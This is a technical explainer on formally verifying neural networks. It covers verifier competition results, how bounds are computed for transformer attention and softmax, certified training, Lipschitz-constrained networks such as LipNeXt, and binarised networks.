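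SafeNLP is also the benchmark closest to language models, but its proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. That model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, shortened to 30 for the benchmark. The classifier, a network with 128 ReLUs, then labels the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The input region is the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of paraphrases, so a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

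The vision transformers account for 6% of the queries but 37% of those that α,β-CROWN left undecided. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every query with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly declared everything proved would be hard to catch. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

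### Does one verifier dominate?

In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks.

König argues against drawing this conclusion from rankings. The study described in the previous section ran its verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would, and also measured how much each added to the others. One measure was the marginal contribution, the number of queries that only that verifier can solve. Another was the Shapley value, which averages a verifier's contribution over all possible orders of adding the verifiers to a collection. The best verifiers complemented each other, and none was consistently better than the rest.

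The clearest example concerns networks with the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh:

| Networks, 600 queries each | Decided by CPU verifiers | Decided by GPU verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, tanh | 556 | 319 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 581 | 307 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 0 | 497 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 0 | 547 |

The verifiers running on ordinary processors (CPUs) did much better than those using graphics cards (GPUs) on handwritten digits, but much worse on colour photographs. α,β-CROWN, one of the two GPU verifiers in these tests, therefore solved far fewer queries on the digits than the CPU verifiers did. König found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN were competitive on fully connected networks but often solved different queries.

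König's results are for older versions of the tools, and α,β-CROWN has since gained a method for splitting on smooth functions. Its lead in 2026 is also partly due to expert tuning. It is the natural first choice for a user with a new network, but if it fails, another tool is still worth trying.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs with 150,528 input values. Verifiers must determine whether slight changes to certain pixels, from a single pixel up to all of them, can change its answer. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

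Mistral Large 4, a current language model, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 7,600 times as many as VGG16. The competition results show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty, so this ratio does not measure how much verifiers need to improve.

The drone controller is the most extreme case. Its network is listed with only 275 parameters, yet PyRAT decided 8 of its 80 queries and proved none of the properties. PyRAT also proved 15 of 18 properties of VGG16, which has about 500,000 times as many parameters. The drone queries had a much shorter time limit, and PyRAT may not handle that type of property well. The property is also more demanding because it concerns the controller's stability across a range of flight states instead of small changes to one input.

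The size of the input region determines how many ReLUs are undecided. VGG16 computes about 13.6 million ReLUs for each photograph. If all of them were undecided, the number of on/off combinations would have about four million digits. The proofs are possible because small changes to the pixels leave nearly all ReLUs fixed on or off. If the region shrinks to a single input, no ReLU is undecided, and the verifier only has to run the network once, however large the network is.

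The number of inputs matters too. The largest two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. Five tools decided all 32 queries about these networks. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters but 3,072 inputs. They also contain attention, whose products and softmax are harder to bound than a ReLU.

Some properties are easy to prove even for the largest models. For example, a language model's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, whatever its weights, because of how softmax is defined. Proving that no text leads the model to give dangerous instructions is harder, because the proof must cover every possible input and requires a precise definition of "dangerous".

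Size still matters when the other factors stay the same. For one benchmark, Kaulen tested image classifiers with α,β-CROWN, giving it 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. All the networks had been trained to be easier to verify. The following results are for CIFAR-10, with two limits on how much each pixel may change:

| Network and limit | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
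| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At the smaller limit, the wider network was more accurate, but it had more than twice as many timeouts and a lower certified accuracy. It may still be the more robust of the two, since its certified accuracy would be 74.61% if the property held in every case that timed out. At the larger limit, width made almost no difference to the number of timeouts. Those networks were trained for larger changes, and they were easier to verify but much less accurate.

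Depth also makes language models harder to verify. Each undecided ReLU loosens the bounds, which leaves more ReLUs undecided in the next layer and loosens the bounds further. VGG16 has 16 layers with weights, while large language models have dozens of transformer layers, each with attention and a feed-forward network.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to bound every ReLU, as a rough calculation shows. The 32-layer model from the previous section has 10,000 ReLUs per layer for each token. If it has eight billion parameters, one run on a text of 1,000 tokens computes 320 million ReLUs and takes about 16 trillion arithmetic operations. If bounding each ReLU takes half as many operations as a run, on average, linear bounds for all of them take about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about a month, without counting attention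 or the optimisation of slopes.

That takes a lot of computation but is possible. However, if the bounds left even 1% of the ReLUs undecided, 3.2 million would remain, and branch and bound would have to repeat much of the calculation after every split. So a larger model needs more computation for each bound, but whether a proof is feasible depends mostly on how tight the bounds stay through all the layers.

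## Why is attention harder to bound, and how far have verifiers got with it?

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies uncertain numbers together and its softmax makes every attention weight depend on all the scores. Verifiers can bound both operations in small classifiers, but the bounds loosen quickly with depth. The largest transformers with published robustness proofs appear to have fewer than ten million parameters in their layers, while even small language models have billions.

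### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

A feed-forward layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight, so linear bounds pass through the multiplication without error. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys to get scores, and attention weights by values to get its output. Both factors in each product vary with the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verifier for transformers, calls this cross-nonlinearity.

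A verifier can still enclose the product between flat planes. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d. Then (x − a)(y − c) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound on xy. The other pairs of limits give three more bounds:

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac
xy ≥ dx + by − bd
xy ≤ dx + ay − ad
xy ≤ cx + by − bc

For x between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, the lower planes are 2x + y − 2 and 4x + 3y − 12, and the upper planes are 4x + y − 4 and 2x + 3y − 6. At the centre of the box, where the product xy is 6, both lower planes give 5 and both upper planes give 7. The plane 2x + y − 2 is exact wherever x = 1 or y = 2, but at x = 3 and y = 4 it gives 8 instead of 12.

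Each plane's largest error is the width of x's range times the width of y's range, here 2 × 2 = 4, and its average error over the box is a quarter of that. If both ranges double in width, both errors quadruple.

Which plane is best depends on how x and y vary together. Suppose both depend on a single input t between −1 and 1, with x = 2 + t and y = 3 − t:

| Method | Upper bound on xy |
|---|---|
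| Intervals | 12 |
| 4x + y − 4 | 10 |
| 2x + 3y − 6 | 8 |
| A blend with weights ¼ and ¾ | 7 |
| True maximum | 6.25 |

The blend is 2.5(x + y) − 5.5, which equals 7 for every t because x + y is always 5 here. Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is a valid upper bound, so a verifier can choose the weights freely.

### Softmax connects every position

With softmax, changing one score changes every weight. Suppose an attention head attends to three positions with fixed values 1, 2 and 5, and each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each weight on its own lies between 0.155 and 0.576. Multiplying these limits by the values and adding the results gives bounds of 1.24 and 4.61 on the output, but the true range is 2.04 to 3.52.

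The separate limits are too loose because they leave out the constraint that the weights add up to 1. For the same range of scores, they allow a total weight of up to 1.73 with three positions and up to 2.67 with a hundred.

Shi and colleagues bound softmax in stages. They enclose each exponential between two straight lines, add up the results, enclose the reciprocal of the sum between two more lines, and then use the planes above to multiply. Every stage adds some error. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method does not force the weights to sum to 1, whereas a 2021 method by Bonaert and colleagues does.

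### How the error grows with depth and length

As with ReLUs, loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers that label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The verifier searches for the largest straight-line distance, or radius, that it can prove one word's vector can move in any direction without changing the label. The table gives average radii over ten reviews of at most 32 tokens.

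| Layers | Radius proved with intervals | Radius proved with linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each added layer shrank the interval radius by a factor of at least several hundred. Linear bounds did far better, but their radius still fell from 48% to 7% of the distance in the last column.

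The true radius lies between the last two columns, because a vector that corresponds to no word could change the label at a shorter distance. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the decline comes from loose bounds and how much from the networks. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the same measure fell more slowly, from 69% with one layer to 29% with three.

Text length matters because attention computes a score between each position and every position in view. In the two-layer and three-layer models, a change to one word reaches every position after the first attention layer, so all later scores are uncertain. A six-layer model with eight heads computes about 49,000 scores for a text of 32 tokens. The 32-layer language model from the previous section, if it has 32 heads per layer, computes about 510 million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens, more than its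 320 million ReLUs. If each query has 128 entries, those scores involve about 66 billion products of two uncertain numbers.

### Verifiers before 2026

CROWN's backward pass takes a lot of computation when it crosses attention layers, because it has to track how the values at each position depend on every position in earlier layers. The number of coefficient matrices therefore grows with the square of the text's length. Shi and colleagues avoid this by working forwards through attention layers and writing the bounds directly in terms of the words that may vary. These bounds are compact when only one or two words may vary. The verifier still works backwards through the other layers, and substitutes the forward bounds when it reaches an attention layer. The number of matrices then grows only in proportion to the length.

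They compared the options on Yelp models with a width of 64, where width means the number of entries in each position's vector:

| Direction | Average radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26 s |

The combination lost almost no precision and took less than a fifth of the time of the fully backward method.

These results are for slightly simplified transformers. Standard models rescale their vectors between layers by dividing by a standard deviation, which adds another division by an uncertain number. Shi and colleagues left this division out and report comparable accuracy without it. They did not test BERT, a widely used text model, because the available bounds were too loose for it.

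Wei and colleagues replace the straight lines around softmax with curves. With two positions, the weight of one is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the other position's score minus its own. Suppose d lies between −2 and 2. When d = 0, the weight is exactly 0.5, and their formulas give these bounds at that point:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curves for the exponential and the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
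| Curves for the logarithm of the weight | 0.324 | 0.665 |

They prove that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the other two, for any number of positions. They prove the same for the lower bound only with two positions; with more, there are exceptions, but these were rare in their experiments. The lower curves are convex and the upper ones concave, so convex optimisation can use them directly, and any tangent to them is a valid straight bound.

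Another approach, published by Liao and colleagues in 2023, replaces softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Like a ReLU, sparsemax consists of linear pieces, so a solver can represent it exactly by choosing which weights are zero. The products in attention remain, and they turn the task into an optimisation problem with quadratic constraints. According to Liu and colleagues, the method permits exact reasoning but scales less well than approximate bounds. It also doesn't verify models trained with softmax.

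All these methods keep the number of tokens fixed, which rules out insertions and deletions. ARC-Tran, a 2024 method by Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni, handles both for decoder-only transformers, the type that most language models use. It relies on the equivalence between a one-layer decoder-only transformer and a two-layer recurrent network, which processes a text from left to right and updates a stored state. Different edited texts often reach the same point after the same number of edits, so a verifier can cover them with one set of bounds instead of checking each separately.

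### Choosing the best plane for each product

Shi and colleagues use the same lower plane and the same upper plane for every product. In 2026, two groups published methods that search for the best blend of planes instead. Huang, Wei and colleagues described theirs in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, and Liu and colleagues called their verifier BuFFeT.

Every blend has the same average error over the box, so average error can't be used to choose between them. The error that matters is the one at the input that comes closest to violating the property, and nobody knows that input in advance. Huang and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to adjust all the blends to raise the final lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other label.

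Liu and colleagues derive the same blends from the bounds for ReLU. If A and B are the two upper planes, the tightest bound is the smaller of them at each point, which equals A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(A − B) gives (1 − α)A + αB, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. The search for slopes described in the previous section then applies unchanged to attention.

They also offer a faster rule that chooses A or B according to whether the range of A − B extends further above or below zero. But the published formula uses separate ranges for the two factors, which makes the range of A − B extend equally far in both directions, so the rule always produces a tie. The gains they measured with it presumably come from how the program computes the ranges or breaks ties.

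Huang and colleagues also tried a curved bound. In the numerical example above, it is xy + ½(x − 2)² + ½(y − 3)² − 1. Its average error is a third smaller than any plane's, but linear propagation can use only the curve's tangents. Each tangent lies on or below one of the blended planes throughout the box, so the blends should work better. They gave a larger average radius in all 18 comparisons.

The improvements over the fixed planes were modest. The next table gives the average radii, as straight-line distances, for models of width 256 when one token may vary.

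| Data and layers | Fixed planes | Blended planes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3232 | 5% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2213 | 5% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1415 | 9% |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3362 | 2% |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2786 | 3% |

Checking a single radius for a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes. Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that it achieved a larger radius in more than 85% of cases. The counts behind this figure include an impossible entry of 54 wins in 50 cases.

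Liu and colleagues tested deeper models, with up to six layers of width 512, and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers. They ran 140 tasks on each of ten models, again letting one word vary. With one layer, the search for blends gave about the same radius as the fixed planes. With six layers, the radius was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. In one case the search gave a smaller radius than the fixed planes.

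These are the best individual results, so they are not comparable with the averages in the table. In another test, on a three-layer model with the radius fixed, blending improved the lower bound on the label's lead by only 0.46% on average. The logarithmic softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues improved it by 1.18%, and using both improved it by 1.61%. The two methods reduce different errors, so a verifier can combine them. With blending, finding the largest provable radius for a six-layer SST model took 16 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds with the fixed planes.

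### Solving the softmax step exactly

In the example with values 1, 2 and 5, a short calculation gives the exact minimum of 2.04. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the same calculation works for any number of positions.

An attention head averages the values, so raising one score moves the average towards that position's value. To make the average as small as possible, one should therefore raise the score of every position whose value is below the average and lower the score of every position whose value is above it. No score needs to stay strictly inside its range. The low values must be the ones with raised scores, so after sorting the values, the only question is how many to raise:

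| Scores raised to 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.67 |
| Value 1 | 2.06 |
| Values 1 and 2 | 2.04 |
| All | 2.67 |

With K positions there are K + 1 candidates instead of 2^K combinations, and the slowest part of the calculation is the sorting.

A verifier first uses CROWN to compute a range for each score and a lower bound for each value, and then applies this step. No method can give a tighter valid bound from these numbers alone. A tighter bound would require more information, such as that two scores always rise together.

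Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on image classifiers that have one attention layer and treat patches of each image as tokens. Each pixel could change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. The rates below are for MNIST handwritten digits and cover only images that the model classifies correctly.

| Task | ε | Proved by CROWN | Proved with exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
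| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Telling a 0 from a 1 is unusually easy, and the gains were smaller in more realistic settings. One model classified clothing images from Fashion-MNIST using a complete transformer block, which has a feed-forward network after the attention layer. For each competing label, the verifier used the better of CROWN's bound and the new one. At ε = 0.02, this raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%. The model's ordinary accuracy was 70.8%.

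On a similar digit classifier, the combined verifier took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.1 for CROWN alone. Almost all the extra time went into computing the ranges and value bounds. The exact softmax step took about 0.0002 seconds.

The comparison with stronger verifiers used very small attention blocks. On 24 test cases with four positions and ε = 0.05, the exact method proved 62.5%, while α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound verifier with ten minutes per case each proved 50%. The exact method took about 0.03 seconds per case, α-CROWN took 1.5 seconds, and branch and bound took more than four minutes. But on a larger block at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN proved 41.0% of cases and the exact method proved 33.7%. α-CROWN adjusts its bounds across the whole network, which can help more than solving one step exactly.

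A further test used synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 positions. The verifier proved 18% of the problems with 4 positions, 0.7% of those with 16, and none with 32 or more. However, the smallest lead an attack could find also shrank, from about 0.25 to 0.01, so the longer problems had a smaller lead to prove. The average gap between this lead and the proved bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

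Softmax is also not always the main source of error. In one tiny diagnostic example, bounding the values separately accounted for more of the remaining error (0.157) than treating the scores as independent (0.048).

### The largest transformers verified so far

The table compares the three methods from 2026. The times are for the largest text models and, in the last column, for the digit classifier with a complete block.

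| | Huang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1–3 | 1–6 | 1 |
| Width | 256 | 512 (TinyBERT: 312) | 16 or 32 in complete blocks |
| Input | Short reviews | Reviews, length not stated | Images of 16 or 49 patches (MNIST) |
| What may vary | One token's vector | One word's vector | Every pixel |
| Gain over the baseline | Average radius up to 10% larger | Radius up to 3.6 times as large | Certified accuracy of 14.0% instead of 5.6% (clothing) |
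| Time | Up to 100 s per radius | 16 min per largest radius | 1.1 s per image |
| Baseline time | Up to 21 s | 11 s | 0.1 s |

The six-layer models tested by Liu and colleagues appear to be the largest transformers with a published proof of robustness. Their stated widths imply about nine million weights in the layers, roughly twice as many as in TinyBERT's layers. These counts exclude each model's table of word vectors, which adds millions more weights, because the verifier starts from the vectors. A model with eight billion weights has more than 800 times as many as the six layers.

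As with other networks, a transformer's size alone is a poor measure of what a verifier has achieved. Even interval bounds could verify three-layer transformers, though only within a radius of less than a billionth. A more useful measure is how much of the input may vary, which for text is still one or two words. Huang and colleagues left out tests with more than three varying positions because the provable radius became too small to compare methods.

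The radius also has no simple meaning for text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few vectors of meaningful words. They suggest combining their verifier with methods that build the region from actual alternatives, as the safeNLP benchmark does with paraphrases.

All of these results are for classifiers that choose between two labels for text or at most ten for images, and none covers generated text. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that for large language models, researchers instead offer guarantees about a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts or the actions taken during a run. These guarantees do not cover the model's own behaviour on every allowed input.

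In principle, a verifier for classifiers could prove something about generated text, because choosing the next token is a classification with one label for each token in the vocabulary. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and the verifier proves that the first token is the same for every prompt in a region, it can add that token to the prompts and repeat the proof for the next one. A reply of 100 tokens would need 100 proofs, each comparing the chosen token with perhaps 50,000 others. When the bounds leave two tokens possible at some step, the verifier has to follow both continuations. After 20 such steps in a row, it would have about a million continuations to follow.

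## Can a model be built or trained so that it is easy to verify?

Image classifiers can be made easy to verify, but they become less accurate. A developer can choose the training method, the layers or the number format to make proofs easier. One such design has made it possible to prove robustness for classifiers with two billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGG16. The most accurate of them correctly labels 57% of the test photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

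### Training on the verifier's bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are on the training examples. Robustness depends on the largest loss anywhere in the allowed region around each example. Computing this largest loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to use an estimate.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and the correct one leads by m. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^−m). For one image, the possible estimates might look like this:

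| Where the lead comes from | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The unchanged image | 2 | 0.13 |
| The worst input an attack finds | 1 | 0.31 |
| The true worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| The lower bound from intervals | −1 | 1.31 |

Adversarial training uses the loss from an attack, which can underestimate the worst case, while certified training uses the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss. Once training has pushed the verifier's lower bound on the correct class's lead above zero for an image, that bound proves that the classifier is robust around the image.

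Interval bounds are convenient for training a network to be easy to verify because they follow a simple formula. If a box has centre c and half-width r, a layer with weights W and constants b turns it into a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights to shrink the final box, with little more computation than ordinary training.

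### Why loose bounds often train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) finds in its experiments that training with a relaxation strictly tighter than intervals led to lower certified robustness than training with intervals. It also proves that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never give a worse result.

This is partly because training changes the network, and with it the tightness of the bounds. In the earlier example, two layers of sums and differences made the intervals twice as wide as the true range. If both units in both layers compute a sum instead, the outputs are 2x₁ + 2x₂, and for inputs between −1 and 1 the intervals give −4 to 4, which is exactly the true range. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a finding by Mao and colleagues that interval training brings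 the intervals closer to the true range, while training with other bounds does not. How loose intervals are on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how loose they will be after interval training.

The other part concerns the optimiser. Some linear-bound methods set the slope of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. When training moves a range across that threshold, the bound jumps. In the earlier two-ReLU example, changing the slope from 0 to 1 raised the upper bound from 1 to 3. Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small, predictable effects, so these jumps disrupt it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* identifies this discontinuity as one cause of the paradox and the bounds' high sensitivity to the weights as another.

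Training on intervals alone restricts the weights so much that accuracy falls. Newer methods therefore combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval loss, the image in the table would have a loss of 0.1 × 1.31 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.41. This is below the true worst case of 0.47, so a low training loss no longer proves that the worst-case loss is low. Proving robustness requires running a verifier such as α,β-CROWN on the finished network. SABR uses an attack to find an input, then computes intervals for a smaller box around it.

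Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, starts by adversarially training one network, the teacher. A second network of the same design, the student, then trains on attacked images to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the unchanged images. The student's loss also includes the interval term.

### The price in accuracy

Each method can trade standard accuracy (on unchanged images) for certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly and proved robust), but published results usually report only one setting per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best available combinations of the two accuracies. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results next to those of AD-CERT. All the networks have the same basic seven-layer design, and the limit applies to each pixel value on a scale from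 0 to 1.

| Method | Limit | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| SABR | 2/255 | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| Intervals only | 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |
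| SABR | 8/255 | 56.06% | 34.26% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |

At the smaller limit, the standard-width network from the 2026 competition did slightly better than all of these on both measures. Classifiers trained only for accuracy can label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Not all of this loss is the price of robustness itself. Melis and colleagues compared each student with its teacher, and also tested both with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks:

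| Network and limit | Standard accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers withstood the attacks more often than the students did, but the verifier could not prove any teacher robust on any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. Ten images are a small sample, and a stronger attack might still defeat the teachers. Certified training made the students' robustness provable but, as far as attacks can show, did not make them more robust. It also lowered their standard accuracy by about 9 points at the smaller limit and 20 at the larger.

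Certified accuracy at the larger limit has barely improved since 2021, when training with intervals alone reached 34.97%. AD-CERT's result five years later was less than one point higher. Standard accuracy rose more, from 48.94% to 53.69%.

Some apparent progress also comes from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues improved several older methods just by choosing better training settings. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, their tuned MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 30.67% at 1/255, compared with 28.19% for the newer AD-CERT. They also note that researchers in this field commonly choose settings based on test-image results. They did the same to keep their figures comparable, but when they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with separate images, the results were almost always worse. The published percentages are therefore somewhat optimistic.

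Even networks trained for verification take a long time to verify. Checking the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and gave the same set of best combinations.

### A proof from one run of the network

SortNet achieves 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, the highest in Melis and colleagues' comparison. Its design limits how fast its output can change, and this limit is called a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is never more than K times the distance between x and x′. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a constant for the whole network, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the network does too.

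Such a network needs no search for a counterexample. Suppose its constant is 1 in Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and the input moves by a distance r. Let the top score fall by a and another score rise by b. The whole list of scores moves by at most r, so a² + b² ≤ r². Under this condition, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, each r/√2, and then a + b = √2·r. The margin between the two scores therefore shrinks by at most √2·r, and the answer cannot change as long as

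r < margin/√2

With a margin of 0.5 between the top two scores, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. It would be only 0.25 if both scores could move by the full distance r at once. The other classes score lower than the runner-up, so overtaking the top class would take an even larger change to the input. The scores from one run of the network are therefore enough to prove that the prediction stays the same within this radius.

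A radius of 0.35 allows one pixel value to change by about 90 of the 255 brightness levels if the others stay the same. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only about 1.6 levels.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives too large a bound for an ordinary network. If each of 32 layers can double a distance, the bound for the whole network is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and a margin of 0.5 is too small to be useful. Keeping every constant at or below 1 avoids this, but that alone can leave tiny margins. If each layer shrinks the differences between classes by 10%, they fall to 3.4% of their original size after 32 layers. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector and preserve all distances.

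### Lipschitz networks with billions of parameters

Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps them orthogonal by multiplying each matrix by a small rotation at every training step. Because the rotations are small, a few matrix multiplications approximate them well. A correction that takes more computation removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

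Most image classifiers combine information from different parts of an image using convolutions, which compute weighted sums over neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to one channel at a time, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and change its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and leaves the rest in place. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Instead of ReLU, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which never increases a distance.

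The next table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Radii are Euclidean distances, and 36/255 is about 0.14.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, extra synthetic images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
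| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The results support the claim that Lipschitz networks can grow to billions of parameters, but the benefit depends on the radius. Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt's gain at radius 36/255 as 3 points, but it is half a point over the best BRONet in their table, with about 23 times as many parameters. BRONet was trained with synthetic images, while LipNeXt did not use them on ImageNet. At radius 1, the gain over LiResNet is 8 points. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii, so the 57.0% standard accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different models.

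Making a network larger without other changes improves certified accuracy only slowly. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening the network from 64 million to 1 billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise it.

A LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with extra synthetic images, reached 92.7% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Without the synthetic images, larger models had higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy, because they overfitted the small training set.

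These figures are hard to compare with those for certified training because the regions have different shapes. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 2/255, the Euclidean distance is 111/255, so a ball with the largest of the three radii, 108/255, does not quite contain the 2/255 box. But that ball also contains images in which a single value has changed by 108/255, which the box excludes.

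### Networks that only count

A binarised network restricts every weight to −1 or 1 and every neuron's output to 0 or 1, so each neuron only checks whether enough of its inputs have particular values. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and constant −1 outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0, which is true exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" are true. A SAT solver can reason about such conditions exactly, without relaxation or rounding.

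Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses joined by "and", and translating the counts into clauses can turn a few hundred neurons into millions of variables and clauses, according to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025). An early study, *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), tested networks with three layers of 100 to 1,000 neurons. On one of the largest, verification ran out of memory with the plain translation, but it found an answer in under ten minutes with a version that reused sums shared by several neurons.

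Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that handles the counts directly. If the neuron above has to output 1 and x₁ is 0, the solver immediately sets x₂ to 0 and x₃ to 1. They also trained their networks to suit the solver, with many zero weights and low thresholds for the counts. Their system verified small convolutional networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 between 338 and 2,441 times faster than an exact verifier handled ordinary networks of the same design. Accuracy was again lower, and their small CIFAR-10 network labelled only about 55% of images correctly, even without training for robustness.

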